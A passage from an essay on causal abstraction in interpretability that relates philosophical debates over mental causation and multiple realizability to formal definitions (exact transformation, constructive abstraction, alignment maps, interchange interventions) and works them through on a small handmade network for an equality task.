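Baumgartner accepts the point for cholesterol but not for minds. Total cholesterol is nothing over and above its parts and has no separate influence that could be confused with theirs. A philosopher who thinks that mental properties have causal powers of their own cannot use this defense. Baumgartner adds that no experiment can show that such powers exist. To tell whether a mental property and its realizer both affect an action or only the realizer does, we would have to change the mental property while holding its realizer fixed, which is impossible. On the revised theory, both always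 count as causes, but only by stipulation.

This is a serious problem for anyone who wants evidence of irreducibly mental causes. It does little damage to the interpretability researcher's claim, in which "second pair differs" means only that H3 + H4 is above 0. The variable is defined from the activations, just as total cholesterol is defined from its parts, so Baumgartner's concession applies to it. The researcher also doesn't suppose that the variable affects the output in addition to H3 and H4. This defense requires accepting that the variable is reducible in this network, but the claim never depended on denying it.

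Weslake replies by changing the rules for building models. Two variables may appear in the same model only if someone could set each to any of its values, whatever the other's value. No model may therefore contain both "second pair differs" and H4, because the second pair can't match while H4 is 1. He then requires an intervention to affect the effect variable only through its target, in every model that contains all three. None of these models includes the realizer, so the realizer cannot disqualify the intervention.

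The words "every model" matter because, as Baumgartner shows, a researcher who needed only one model could leave out a common cause of the manipulation and the effect and mistake their correlation for causation. Weslake's rule prevents this mistake because some other model will include the common cause.

Weslake is less satisfied with his solution when the low-level states that suffice for an effect do not determine the high-level property. On many theories, for instance, what a thought is about depends partly on the thinker's surroundings. A single model can then include both the thought and the neural cause, and in that model the thought has no effect. A different model does show the thought as a cause, but Weslake thinks that having to rely on it reveals a weakness in interventionism. A claim about what a network's activations represent could face the same difficulty if representation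 depends on how the network was trained. The difficulty does not arise for the claim that "H3 + H4 is above 0" affects the answer, because the activations determine whether the sum is above 0.

Stern and Eva accept that a property and its realizer can appear in the same model, but reply that a missing arrow in one model does not prove there is no causal relation. Birth control pills can promote thrombosis directly and also reduce its risk by preventing pregnancy. If the two effects cancel exactly, a model containing only the pills and thrombosis will have no arrow between them, even though the pills affect thrombosis. So Stern and Eva require only that some suitable model contain a path of arrows from the cause to its effect.

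The dispute is then about which models are suitable. The usual rule is that a model must not omit a common cause of two of its variables. A realizer does not cause the property it realizes, so a model can leave it out, and in that model the high-level property can be a cause. Defenders of Kim can insist on a stricter rule, that models must include common realizers too. Stern and Eva do not claim to settle this, but they offer a compromise. Roughly, a model may omit a realizer if, once we know the high-level value, the realizer gives no further information about the other variables. Total cholesterol fails this test because a change in the total could come from either of its two kinds.

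Stern and Eva note that the compromise resembles List and Menzies's condition. When objects are limited to 0 and 1, the original handmade network satisfies the compromise but the damaged copy does not. Stern and Eva admit that few high-level variables would satisfy it perfectly. For example, economists say that productivity affects growth, but hours worked and the value of output probably carry further information about growth. High-level variables in trained networks probably won't satisfy it perfectly either, since two realizers of the same value will seldom have exactly equal effects on every later unit.

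### Which variables to compare

These replies show how a high-level variable can be a cause once someone has chosen it. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist’s ‘Variables Problem’*, argues that interventionists can't say which level gives the better explanation until they limit which variables can be chosen. Woodward lets almost anything with at least two values count as a variable. To favor explanations at the right level, he also requires proportionality, which Franklin-Hall reads as a one-to-one match between the values of the cause and those of the effect.

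The pigeon in the earlier example pecks at anything red. A variable with the values "red" and "not red" matches "pecks" and "does not peck". But so does a variable with the values "scarlet" and "cyan", and proportionality gives no reason to prefer the first. List and Menzies in effect restrict the variables in advance, because they always contrast a property with its absence. They avoid this result because "not scarlet" includes other reds, which the pigeon also pecks at.

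Franklin-Hall then considers requiring that the values of the cause cover all the ways the effect could come about or fail to. By this standard, "red or not red" is better than "scarlet or cyan". But the pigeon might also peck if someone gave it food, tickled its chin or stimulated its cerebellum. A variable with the values "red target, food, tickling or stimulation" and "none of these" covers more cases, so it is better still. The resulting explanation is so abstract that it is nearly empty. Franklin-Hall argues that adding a preference for stable causal relations doesn't solve the problem either.

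The same thing happens with the network. If H3 is 0 and the first pair matches, the two values of H4 correspond exactly to "no" and "yes", so an explanation that mentions only H4 is proportional. At the other extreme, a variable could have the first value "exactly one pair differs, or someone has overwritten a later unit to make the output positive". This variable covers more cases than the algorithm's variables, but it does little more than describe the answer, and an algorithm built on it would have no intermediate steps. The three-step algorithm falls between these extremes, and proportionality does not select it.

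The philosopher Thomas Blanchard has replied that interventionism does favor moderately abstract explanations. For interventionists, an explanation should identify interventions that would have changed the outcome. Very specific explanations identify too few of them, and very abstract ones give too little detail about what to change. This is a plausible reason to prefer "second pair differs" to both extremes, since an engineer can use it to decide what to alter without being limited to one unit. But many groupings of a network's states are equally abstract, and the reply gives no reason to prefer one of them to another.

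When experimenters can overwrite a network's activations, the choice of variables matters more than whether high-level properties have causal powers of their own. An experimenter can swap H3 and H4 and see whether the answer changes, and both sides of the exclusion debate will predict the same result. But the experimenter must first decide to treat those two states as the same value of one variable, and neither proportionality nor a preference for moderate abstraction is enough to determine that choice.

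## How causal abstraction relates a network to a high-level model

In causal abstraction, the choice of variables is part of the hypothesis. A researcher proposes two rules. The first, called a state map, is a fixed rule that assigns values of the algorithm's variables to the network's states. The second pairs interventions on the network with interventions on the algorithm. The theory defines what must happen under those interventions for the algorithm to be a correct causal description of the network.

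### Exact transformation

Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, asked when two causal models can both be right about the same system. For example, physicists can describe a litre of gas by the motions of about 10²² molecules or by its temperature and pressure. To predict the effect of heating the gas, they could work out the new motion of every molecule and then calculate the temperature and pressure, or they could use a model that includes only temperature and pressure. The two models are consistent if both methods give the same answer for every intervention.

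Rubenstein and colleagues state this for models with random variables. A network's activations follow from its input without any randomness, so Geiger, Harding and Icard use a simpler version. Let L be the low-level model and H the high-level model, and let Run(M) be the values that all the variables take when model M runs. L_i is the low-level model after intervention i, τ is the state map, and ω is the rule that turns low-level interventions into high-level ones. H is an exact transformation of L if, for every intervention i in a specified set,

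τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

On the left, we intervene on the network, run it, and translate the result into high-level values. On the right, we translate the intervention, then run the algorithm. The two sides must agree on the value of every high-level variable, not only on the answer.

The definition puts two further conditions on ω. Every high-level intervention must be the counterpart of at least one intervention on the network. ω must also preserve order, meaning that if one low-level intervention keeps all the settings of another and adds more, its high-level counterpart must keep all the settings of the other's counterpart. Several low-level interventions may share one high-level counterpart, and they usually have to if the high-level model is to be simpler.

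Total cholesterol, which interventionists used as an example of a variable that we can change only by changing its parts, fails this test. As Rubenstein and colleagues explain, low-density cholesterol raises the risk of heart disease and high-density cholesterol lowers it. Suppose one diet raises low-density cholesterol by 10 units and another raises high-density cholesterol by 10. Both diets have the same effect on the total, so they correspond to the same high-level intervention, and a model in which only total cholesterol affects heart disease must predict the same risk for both. But the first diet raises the risk and the second lowers it, so no such model can satisfy the equation. Trials of different diets have led to opposite conclusions about total cholesterol.

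The failure depends on which interventions we consider. If every available diet changed only low-density cholesterol and left the other kind fixed, total cholesterol would predict the risk correctly. A claim of exact transformation is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the interventions it covers.

### Constructive abstraction

An exact transformation can map states so that the value of one high-level variable depends on every activation in the network. But a researcher who reports that a network checks the first pair usually wants to identify the part that does so. Constructive abstraction therefore requires each high-level variable to correspond to a specific part of the network. Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern introduced it explicitly in 2019, although Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues find the idea implicit in work from the 1990s.

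The researcher first assigns each high-level variable X a group of low-level variables, Π_X. The groups must not overlap, and the researcher may leave some low-level variables out altogether. Next, each X gets a map π_X from the joint values of its group to the values of X. These choices determine both rules:

- τ applies every π_X to its own group.
- ω turns "set the whole group Π_X to v" into "set X to π_X(v)".

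H is a constructive abstraction of L if these two rules make H an exact transformation of L. An intervention on only part of a group, or on a variable the researcher left out, has no high-level counterpart.

In the journal version of *Causal Abstraction* (2025), Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues show that every such scheme consists of three operations: dropping variables, merging variables into groups, and merging values. The third needs the most care, as their own example happens to illustrate. A small network finds the larger of two positive numbers, x1 and x2. It has three middle units, and its output is half their sum:

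- U1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
- U2 = ReLU(x2 − x1)
- U3 = x1 + x2

For the inputs 5 and 3, the units U1, U2 and U3 have the values 2, 0 and 8, and the network outputs 5. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues drop U3, merge U1 and U2 into one variable, and then reduce that variable's values to two, "the first number is at least as large" and "the second is larger". The resulting algorithm checks which number is larger and outputs it.

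They present this algorithm as a constructive abstraction. It is correct on every ordinary run but fails under intervention. Suppose we keep the inputs 5 and 3 but set U1 and U2 to 0 and 3, the values they take on the inputs 1 and 4. In the algorithm, this sets the comparison to "the second is larger", so it outputs the second number, 3. The network outputs half of 0 + 3 + 8, which is 5.5. The size of the difference affects the network's output, so we can't merge all the values with the same sign.

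### The handmade network

Geiger, Harding and Icard built their thirteen-variable network so that the three-step algorithm for the equality task would be a constructive abstraction of it. They group the variables as follows.

| High-level variable | Low-level group | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| A1, A2, A3, A4 | X1, X2, X3, X4, one each | same value |
| B1 ("first pair same") | H1 and H2 | 1 if H1 = H2, otherwise 0 |
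| B2 ("second pair same") | H3 and H4 | 1 if H3 = H4, otherwise 0 |
| C (the answer) | Y | 1 ("yes") if Y is 0 or less, otherwise 0 |
| none | G1, G2, G3, G4 | left out |

We can check the match by hand. Let a be the gap between the first two objects, |x1 − x2|, and b the gap between the other two, |x3 − x4|. One of H1 and H2 is always 0 and the other is equal to the gap, so H1 + H2 = a, and in the same way H3 + H4 = b. In the second layer, G1 + G2 is |a − b|, G3 is a, and G4 is b. The whole network therefore computes

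Y = ReLU(|a − b| − 0.99(a + b))

When every object is 0 or 1, there are only four cases.

| a | b | Value before the last ReLU | Y | Network's answer | Algorithm's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes | yes |
| 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | no | no |
| 0 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | no | no |
| 1 | 1 | −1.98 | 0 | yes | yes |

The table shows that the answers agree on ordinary runs, but the definition also requires them to agree under interventions. On ordinary runs, the pair (H1, H2) can be (0, 0), (1, 0) or (0, 1). For each of the sixteen inputs, an experimenter can leave this pair alone or set it to any of these three values, and can do the same with (H3, H4). This gives 16 × 4 × 4 = 256 low-level interventions. They correspond to 16 × 3 × 3 = 144 high-level ones, because (1, 0) and (0, 1) both mean "different".

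The four rows cover all 256 cases, so we don't have to run each one. The later units respond only to the sums H1 + H2 and H3 + H4, and each sum is 0 or 1 whether it comes from the input or from the experimenter. When the experimenter leaves a pair alone, its sum is 0 exactly when the two objects match, so B1 and B2 are also correct. The algorithm is therefore a constructive abstraction of the network for objects 0 and 1.

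One intervention from the start of the report, setting H4 to 0 on the input 1, 1, 0, 1, changes only part of a group. Under this definition, it has a high-level counterpart only because H3 was already 0, so the experimenter in effect set the whole group to 0, 0.

The result also depends on excluding states that no input produces. If an experimenter sets H1 and H2 both to 1, the state map gives "first pair same" because they are equal. But their sum is 2, and the rest of the network responds as if the pair differed. If the second pair matches, Y is 0.02 and the network's answer is "no", while the algorithm predicts "yes". Geiger, Harding and Icard avoid such cases by limiting constructive abstraction to interventions with values that occur on actual inputs. Changing the rule for B1 to "1 if H1 + H2 = 0" also works, because it classifies this state correctly. The two rules agree on every ordinary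 run, so only an intervention that creates a state no input produces can distinguish them.

### Where the match breaks down

The network's equations also apply to objects other than 0 and 1. If one pair matches exactly and the other has a gap of a, the output is 0.01 × a, which is above 0 for any gap, so the answer "no" is always correct. Two matching pairs always give 0. Errors can occur only when both pairs differ. If a is the larger gap, the value before the last ReLU is

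(a − b) − 0.99(a + b) = 0.01a − 1.99b

This is positive when a is more than 199 times b. For a = 1 and b = 0.001, the output is about 0.008, so the network's answer is "no". The correct answer is "yes", because both pairs differ. The earlier failure with gaps of 1 and 300 is another example.

The algorithm is therefore a constructive abstraction of the network when the objects are whole numbers from 0 to 199, since no two gaps can then differ by a factor of more than 199. Adding 200 breaks the match, because the network makes errors when the gaps are exactly 1 and 200. These errors affect only 1,600 of the roughly 1.6 billion possible inputs, so random testing would probably take hundreds of thousands of inputs to find one.

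Changing the weight from 0.99 moves the limit, but no weight makes this design correct for all numbers. With a weight c between 0 and 1, errors begin when the gaps differ by a factor above (1 + c)/(1 − c). Raising c to 0.999 raises the limit to 1,999 but shrinks the signal for "no" from 0.01 × a to 0.001 × a. With c = 1, the output is always 0, so every answer is "yes".

So the question of whether this network carries out the three-step algorithm has no answer until we specify the objects. The weights and the state map are the same whichever objects we choose.

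### Why trained networks need a translation

Constructive abstraction requires groups of activations that don't overlap. The handmade network has them by design, because H1 and H2 respond only to the first pair. Training rarely produces such clean groups. Geiger, Harding and Icard note that neural network research in the 1980s showed that trained networks tend to spread each piece of information over many units and use each unit for several pieces. They could not find a constructive abstraction of a network that had learned the equality task when they used sets of units as the groups.

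Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues give an example with only two units. Let P1 and P2 each be 0 or 1. We can read them as "first pair same" and "second pair same", and the network should output 1 only if both are 1. Its two middle units contain P1 and P2 in coordinates turned by 20 degrees:

- K1 = 0.94 × P1 + 0.34 × P2
- K2 = −0.34 × P1 + 0.94 × P2

The output unit reverses the rotation, adds the two results and checks whether the sum is 2.

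Suppose only the second pair matches, so K1 is 0.34 and K2 is 0.94. An experimenter wants to set "first pair same" to 1 and leave the second pair alone, which should change the output to 1. K1 is 0.94 when only the first pair matches, so the experimenter copies that value into K1. Both units are now 0.94, the sum after reversing the rotation is about 1.77, and the output is still 0. The correct intervention changes both units, K1 to 1.28 and K2 to 0.60.

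Grouping the units differently does not help. If K1 and K2 are in separate groups, each group mixes both facts. If they are in one group, the two facts become a single high-level variable, so nobody can intervene on one fact alone.

The remedy is to describe the network in new coordinates before grouping anything. An alignment map, here φ, is an invertible function from the network's states to states in the new coordinates. If F stands for all the network's functions together, the translated model has the functions

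F*(v) = φ(F(φ⁻¹(v)))

Translating the model means converting the new coordinates back to activations, applying the network's functions, and converting the result to the new coordinates. This loses no information because φ is invertible, and Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues prove that the translated model is always an exact transformation of the original. In the example, φ rotates the coordinates back by 20 degrees, so the new variables are P1 and P2, and each can form its own group.

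Overwriting one variable in the new coordinates corresponds to a more complicated operation on K1 and K2. The experimenter lets the network compute K1 and K2, converts them to the new coordinates, overwrites one coordinate and converts back. The final values of K1 and K2 therefore depend on the values the network computed. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues use the term "interventional" for any operation that replaces a model's functions with new ones that may depend on the old.

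Interventionals include every possible change to a model, so the theory allows only families of them that behave like ordinary interventions. Two operations on different variables must give the same result in either order, and a second operation on the same variable must override the first. Setting individual digits of a whole number meets both conditions. We can change 472 to 435 by setting the tens digit to 3 and the units digit to 5 in either order, and setting the tens digit again overrides the earlier choice. Flipping a variable between 0 and 1 fails the second condition, because a second flip restores the original value instead of giving the same result as a single flip.

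A rotation is a modest translation, and Geiger, Harding and Icard also describe a more drastic one. Their circuit has the same four inputs as the equality algorithm, but only these further variables:

- D1 = 1 if the first pair matches
- D2 = 1 if the final answer is "yes", computed from all four inputs at once
- C = D2

No variable represents whether the second pair matches, but D1 and D2 are equal exactly when it does. We can therefore replace D2 with a new variable that is 1 when D1 = D2, and this step is invertible. The translated model is the three-step algorithm.

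To set "first pair same" to 0 in this circuit, an experimenter must set D1 to 0 and replace D2's function with one that outputs 1 when A3 and A4 differ. The circuit then does what the algorithm predicts. But it is natural to doubt that the circuit was following the algorithm all along, since the experimenter had to rebuild part of the circuit to intervene.

### What "implements" means on this account

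Abstraction-under-translation combines the two steps. Given a class 𝒞 of permitted alignment maps, such as all rotations, H is an abstraction-under-translation of L relative to 𝒞 if some map in 𝒞 turns L into a model that has H as a constructive abstraction. Rubenstein and colleagues proved that composing two exact transformations gives another exact transformation, so the original equation still holds across both steps.

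Geiger, Harding and Icard propose that a system implements an algorithm if and only if the algorithm is an abstraction-under-translation of the system, relative to a suitable class of maps. Philosophers such as David Chalmers had already argued that an implementation must mirror the causal structure of the computation. The new definition gives "mirror" an exact meaning.

The relation holds between two causal models, so we have to describe a brain as a causal model before we can ask whether it implements an algorithm. This step is easy for a neural network. Whether a system implements an algorithm also depends on which maps 𝒞 includes. The network that learned the equality task implements the three-step algorithm if we allow rotations, but the researchers' search gives no reason to think it does if we allow no translation at all. The circuit with D1 and D2 implements the algorithm only if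 𝒞 includes maps that recombine variables in the way just described. Researchers disagree about how wide 𝒞 should be.

### Approximate abstraction

Exact transformation fails completely if even one intervention gives the wrong result, and few trained networks could meet that standard. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues therefore define a graded version. It needs a measure of the distance between two high-level states, a probability distribution over interventions, and a statistic such as the average. The degree of approximation is then

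Statistic over i of Distance(τ(Run(L_i)), Run(H_ω(i)))

One of their examples compares ordinary addition with a coarser model that adds only multiples of ten. To compare the two, we round every number down to a multiple of ten. For 17 + 25, the coarse model gives 10 + 20 = 30, while the true sum, 42, rounds down to 40. This error of 10 occurs whenever the last digits add up to ten or more, as they do in 45 of the 100 combinations, so the average error across all combinations is 4.5.

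Whether a network counts as a good match for an algorithm can depend on the statistic used. Suppose a wrong answer counts as a distance of 1. For the handmade network with whole numbers from 0 to 200, averaging over random inputs gives a near-perfect match, because the network and the algorithm agree about 99.9999% of the time. But Beckers, Frederick Eberhardt and Halpern proposed using the maximum distance instead, which makes the match as bad as possible because at least one input gives the wrong answer.

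The error rate also depends on the distribution of inputs. A user whose inputs often combine a very small gap with a very large one would see many more errors from the same network. This resembles Sober's point that the risk from smoking depends on the mix of carcinogens. In the journal version, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues treat this flexibility as an advantage, because safety may require a perfect match on some kinds of input but not on others. Because of the same flexibility, we learn little from a high score unless the researcher reports the distribution and the statistic.

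A researcher could instead look for a high-level model that fits exactly. For the handmade network, such a model could replace "first pair same" and "second pair same" with the two gaps, a and b, and make the answer depend on their ratio. This model makes no errors, but it is little more than the network's own formula. Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that, strictly speaking, an imperfect network implements the algorithm with the errors built in, not the simpler one. They add that the simpler algorithm may still explain more. For example, we can call the network's answer for gaps of 1 and 200 a mistake only by comparing it with the algorithm that returns "yes" whenever both pairs differ.

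### Compositional definitions

By 2026, researchers had proposed many related definitions of abstraction. In *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, Lorenz and Tull (2026) bring several of them under one definition using category theory, the mathematics of how processes combine. They treat a model as a set of components that fit together, along with a set of queries, or questions we can put to the model, such as what the outputs are given the inputs and an intervention on B1. An abstraction links high-level and low-level queries and must satisfy a general form of the equation above, so running the low-level query and then applying the state map gives the same result as applying the state map and then running the high-level query.

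Causal abstraction can map interventions in either direction. An upward abstraction starts from specific low-level interventions, such as setting H1 to 0 and H2 to 1, and assigns each a high-level counterpart. A downward abstraction starts from the form of a high-level intervention, such as setting B1 to an unspecified value, and assigns it a low-level counterpart, in this case setting H1 and H2 to unspecified values. Most researchers have presented causal abstraction as upward. Lorenz and Tull argue that the downward version is more basic because it depends only on which variables correspond, not on particular values.

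Lorenz and Tull's approach also suggests a stricter requirement, which they call mechanism-level abstraction. Each function in the high-level model must correspond to its own arrangement of low-level components, and the two must agree in isolation from the rest. In the handmade network, for example, the equations for H1 and H2 would have to match the function for B1, and the equations from there to the output would have to match the function for C. Lorenz and Tull prove that this requirement amounts to extra conditions on how the low-level variables are grouped, but leave open how often typical abstractions satisfy them. The stricter notion is attractive for interpretability because a researcher who attributes a three-step algorithm to a network normally means that each step happens somewhere in it.

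### When learned groups keep their causal meaning

Researchers often use a second learned system to divide a network's activations into blocks that each represent one concept. Training may determine the blocks but not the coordinates inside them, so two training runs can produce different coordinates for the same block. Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) ask which changes of coordinates are harmless in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*.

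They prove that an invertible change of description preserves every constructive abstraction built on the blocks if and only if it does no more than change the coordinates within each block invertibly and then move coordinates to new positions, provided that we keep track of which block each coordinate belongs to. Any change that mixes information from different blocks fails to preserve at least one abstraction.

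Their simplest counterexample has two binary variables, X1 and X2, each forming its own block. The new description keeps X2 but replaces X1 with a variable that is 1 when X1 and X2 differ. Setting X1 to 0 just overwrites X1 in the old description, but in the new one it copies the current value of X2 into the new variable, so the result depends on the state of the model. The equation for exact transformation still holds, but the abstraction is no longer constructive, because recovering X1 now requires both variables. The translation for the circuit with D1 and D2 also recombines two variables, which is why setting "first pair same" required a new function for D2.

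The theorem concerns all abstractions on a given set of blocks, but a change that mixes blocks may leave a particular abstraction intact. Zaghw and colleagues give an example that fits the equality task with objects 0 and 1. Suppose the new description flips both objects in the first pair whenever the third object is 1. This mixes the two pairs, but flipping both objects never affects whether they match. The change therefore preserves the meaning of "first pair same" and "second pair same", but not of a high-level model that records the individual objects.

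Zaghw and colleagues also tested whether an intervention could carry over from one learned description to another. They generated artificial data from two concepts and two nuisance factors, and trained one reference model and ten others to compress the data into two blocks and reconstruct it. Many block values can represent the same concept value, and the abstraction gives no reason to prefer any of them. To set a concept to a chosen value, they used the matching block value closest to the current state. They then converted the edited block into the other models' coordinates.

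The edits worked in all four models that received them. The error was at most 0.012 on a scale normalized to the variation in the data, compared with about 0.007 for the same edits in the reference model. Zaghw and colleagues had excluded the other six models before the test because they did not reconstruct the data accurately. They had also designed the models to match the way they generated the data, and used the known concept values to identify the blocks. The experiment supports the claim that good blocks can keep their causal meaning from one training run to another. But the theorem assumes such blocks are already available, and a researcher with an ordinary trained network first has to find them.

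## What causal abstraction requires beyond token-level correspondence

Fodor and the theorists of causal abstraction both hold that high-level states correspond to low-level ones, but this correspondence can vary in scope. It may cover only what happens on actual runs, everything an experimenter could make happen in one network, or every system that could ever have the high-level state. Fodor argued about particular events and universal kinds, the first and third cases, but the interpretability method needs the second.

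### Three strengths of correspondence

The weakest correspondence is a pairing, which matches the network's state in each actual run with a state of the algorithm. On the input 1, 1, 0, 1, for example, the handmade network has H4 at 1 and the other first-layer units at 0, and the pairing matches this state with "first pair same, second pair different". A complete pairing has one entry for every actual run and no others.

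A fixed state map is a stronger requirement than token-level correspondence. The researcher gives one rule for the network that must yield the right high-level values both on ordinary runs and after interventions. The rule assigns each variable a value based only on the activations in that variable's group, so the same activations cannot get different values on different inputs. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues allow some activation patterns to have no value, but they require at least one pattern for every high-level value.

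The strongest correspondence is a universal match, in which each high-level kind corresponds to a single low-level kind in every possible system. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and Multiple Realizability* illustrates this with units of mass. If having a mass of 1 kilogram is the same property as having a mass of 2.2 pounds, then nothing could have one without the other, and a single possible exception would refute the identity.

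Exceptions are easy to construct in neural networks. We can put the four first-layer units of the handmade network in any of 24 orders, moving each unit's weights with it, and the network will compute exactly what it did before. Suppose we swap H1 and H2 with H3 and H4. In the original, activity in the first unit alone means that the first pair differs, while in the copy it means that the second pair differs. No statement about numbered units fits both networks, although each has a state map that works perfectly. Someone might still find a more abstract low-level kind that the two share, but the researcher can proceed without one.

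| Correspondence | What it must cover | Which position requires it |
|---|---|---|
| Pairing | States that occur on actual runs | The token-level view |
| Fixed state map | Ordinary runs and interventions in one network | Causal abstraction |
| Universal match | Every system that could have the high-level state | Type-type reduction |

The top row is slightly unfair to Fodor, who also wanted the realizers of a kind to share whatever makes them members of it. That condition suggests a fixed state map. But he never turned it into a test, and he set no limit on exceptions, so his view guarantees only a pairing.

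### Sixteen pairings and 256 swaps

The equality task has sixteen inputs when the objects are 0 and 1, so the pairing has sixteen entries. We make each entry by running the network and the algorithm on the same input and recording both states. This always works if the network's hidden states differ whenever the algorithm's states do.

Token-level correspondence is easy to achieve. A hidden layer that only copied the four inputs would have it with the three-step algorithm, and also with the rival algorithm that compares A1 with A3 and A2 with A4. The first layer of the handmade network, however, can't be paired on its own with the rival algorithm. It has only nine joint states across the sixteen inputs, and all four of its units are at 0 for both 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1, 1, 0, 0, even though A1 and A3 match in the first input and differ in the second.

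An interchange intervention tests more than the pairing does. The experimenter runs the network on one input, the base, but gives one group of activations the values they take on another input, the source. If the group stands for B1, "first pair same", the algorithm predicts the answer by taking B1 from the source and B2 from the base. Any of the sixteen inputs can be the base and any can be the source, so there are 16 × 16 = 256 swaps for B1 and another 256 for B2. (The earlier check by hand also came to 256 interventions, but those were the ways to set both groups at once.) In sixteen of the swaps for each variable, the source is the same as the base and nothing changes. The pairing determines the results of those sixteen swaps, but not of the other 240.

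The circuit that Geiger, Harding and Icard built from D1 and D2 shows how badly the other 240 cases can fail. Its output copies D2, which depends on the inputs but not on D1. The correspondence is still perfect, because D1 always equals B1, and D1 equals D2 exactly when the second pair matches.

Suppose the base input is 1, 1, 0, 1 and the source input is 1, 0, 0, 0. The two values in the first pair differ in the source, and the two values in the second pair differ in the base, so the algorithm predicts "yes" after the swap. In the handmade network, the experimenter copies H1 = 1 and H2 = 0 from the source. Both gaps are now 1, the output is 0, and the answer is "yes". In the circuit, D1 changes from 1 to 0, but the output depends only on D2, so the answer is still "no".

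Swapping D1 never changes the circuit's answer for the base. This agrees with the algorithm only when the base and the source have the same value for "first pair same", as eight sources do for each base. We can compare the circuit's score with those of the handmade network and the damaged copy that lacks connections from H3.

| | Ordinary inputs that fit the algorithm | Swaps of "first pair same" that fit the algorithm |
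|---|---|---|
| Handmade network | 16 of 16 | 256 of 256 |
| Damaged copy | 12 of 16 | 192 of 256 |
| Circuit with D1 and D2 | 16 of 16 | 128 of 256 |

The circuit answers every ordinary input correctly, but its score on the swaps is what we would expect from coin flips, lower than that of a network that gets a quarter of the inputs wrong. A translation that recombines D1 and D2 would raise the score to 256, but only by letting the experimenter replace D2's function during the intervention. The algorithm fails as long as D1 itself must correspond to B1.

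A researcher can't dismiss a failed swap by claiming that the state map doesn't cover it. Geiger, Harding and Icard explain in a note that every high-level input must have a counterpart among the network's inputs, so the map must assign a value to whatever activations those inputs produce. A swap inserts only such activations, so constructive abstraction always covers it.

The researcher also has to compare the swaps with the algorithm one at a time. In *From Type to Token*, Delbianco, Tohmé and Bodanza (2026) make a related point about causal models in general. A model's equations are type-level because the same function applies to every individual, whereas the effect of an intervention on one individual is a token-level fact. They object that the usual methods average these effects over a population, and that when the effects vary enormously, the average may not describe any individual.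 Their distinction is between populations and individuals, not high and low levels, but it matters for scoring swaps.

Changing B1 from 0 to 1 turns a "no" into a "yes" when the second pair matches, and a "yes" into a "no" when it differs. Each happens on eight of the sixteen inputs. B1's average effect on the answer is therefore zero, although B1 affects the answer on every input. D1's average effect in the circuit is also zero, because D1 does nothing. A researcher who looked only at average effects could not tell the handmade network from the circuit.

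### When one high-level value has two effects

Most theories of intervention assume that it doesn't matter how we set a variable to a given value. Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, point out that this assumption often fails for variables defined in terms of other variables. They call a manipulation ambiguous when the chosen value does not determine the values of the underlying causes.

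Their example is total cholesterol, with invented figures for the risk of heart disease.

| High-density cholesterol | Low-density cholesterol | Total | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 40% |
| High | Low | Medium | 10% |
| Low | High | Medium | 80% |
| High | High | High | 30% |

In a hypothetical population, 20% of people have high levels of high-density cholesterol and, independently, 40% have high levels of low-density cholesterol. About 48% have heart disease. A doctor who sets everyone's total cholesterol to "medium" might cut this to 10% or raise it to 80%, depending on which kind the treatment leaves high. Among people whose total is already medium, the rate is 61%, which neither treatment would produce.

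To describe how a medium total cholesterol level affects the heart, we could report both figures, weight them by how likely each treatment is, or admit that we can't tell. Spirtes and Scheines warn against reporting one figure as if it were the only one, as a randomized trial would. If the drug in the trial happens to raise high-density cholesterol, the result will be 10%, and the data won't show that another drug with the same effect on total cholesterol could have the opposite effect on the heart.

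The problem arises even when the outcome is deterministic. *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (2025) gives a version in which, for nine people in ten, heart disease occurs exactly when LDL cholesterol is high and HDL cholesterol is low. If we hold every background factor fixed for one of these people, they develop heart disease with high LDL and low HDL but not with low LDL and high HDL, even though their total cholesterol is the same in both cases. The outcome is therefore not a function of this person's total cholesterol.

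Causal abstraction rules out such a variable, as the earlier example of the two diets showed, so the researcher has to split the value in two or give up the model. The token-level view requires neither. Every instance of a medium total is a particular combination of the two kinds, with a complete physical account of how it leads to illness or health, and Fodor could treat the less common outcome as an exception to a law about totals. The damaged copy of the network has the same fault. Of its 256 swaps for "second pair same", 64 fail, exactly those in which the source activates H3.

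Spirtes and Scheines then change the figures so that the risk is 10% for a low total, 80% for a high one, and 30% for a medium total however it comes about. Total cholesterol is now a good variable for predicting heart disease. But in their example high-density cholesterol also causes another illness, which affects 20% of people whose high-density level is low and 90% of those whose level is high. The effect of a medium total on that illness still depends on how the doctor produces it. Whether a grouping is sound therefore depends on which effect is being modeled, and adding a variable to the high-level model may invalidate a state map that worked before.

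The revised example relies on two probabilities being exactly equal. Standard methods for inferring causes from data assume that such coincidences don't happen, and Spirtes and Scheines have to relax that assumption to allow for this one. Similarly, H3 and H4 in the network are interchangeable because their weights into each later unit are equal, which would almost never happen if the weights were chosen at random. If many different patterns in a trained network have the same effect, training probably caused this, provided that the researcher didn't tailor the map to get this result. A successful set of swaps therefore provides information that a pairing doesn't.

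Another way to handle ambiguity is to specify how each high-level intervention will be carried out. *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models* (2021) includes this in the model as a set of probabilities over low-level interventions. With the original figures, setting the total to medium gives a risk of 45% if half of all diets raise each kind, and 73% if nine in ten raise the low-density kind.

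In an experiment on a network, the choice of sources determines how often each hidden unit produces a given high-level value. With all sixteen inputs as sources, "second pair differs" comes from H3 half the time and from H4 the other half. If a researcher's sources never had a 1 followed by a 0 in the second pair, they would never activate H3, and the damaged copy would pass every swap for "second pair same".

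### What the token-level view contributes

Fodor's argument from multiple realization implies that a high-level state can be real even if its instances share no neural pattern. Suppose a researcher trains ten networks on the equality task and finds "first pair same" in different units each time, and in several different patterns within each network. This variation alone doesn't show that the researcher has only given one name to many things. If we required a common pattern, reordering a network's units would be enough to refute any claim about its algorithm.

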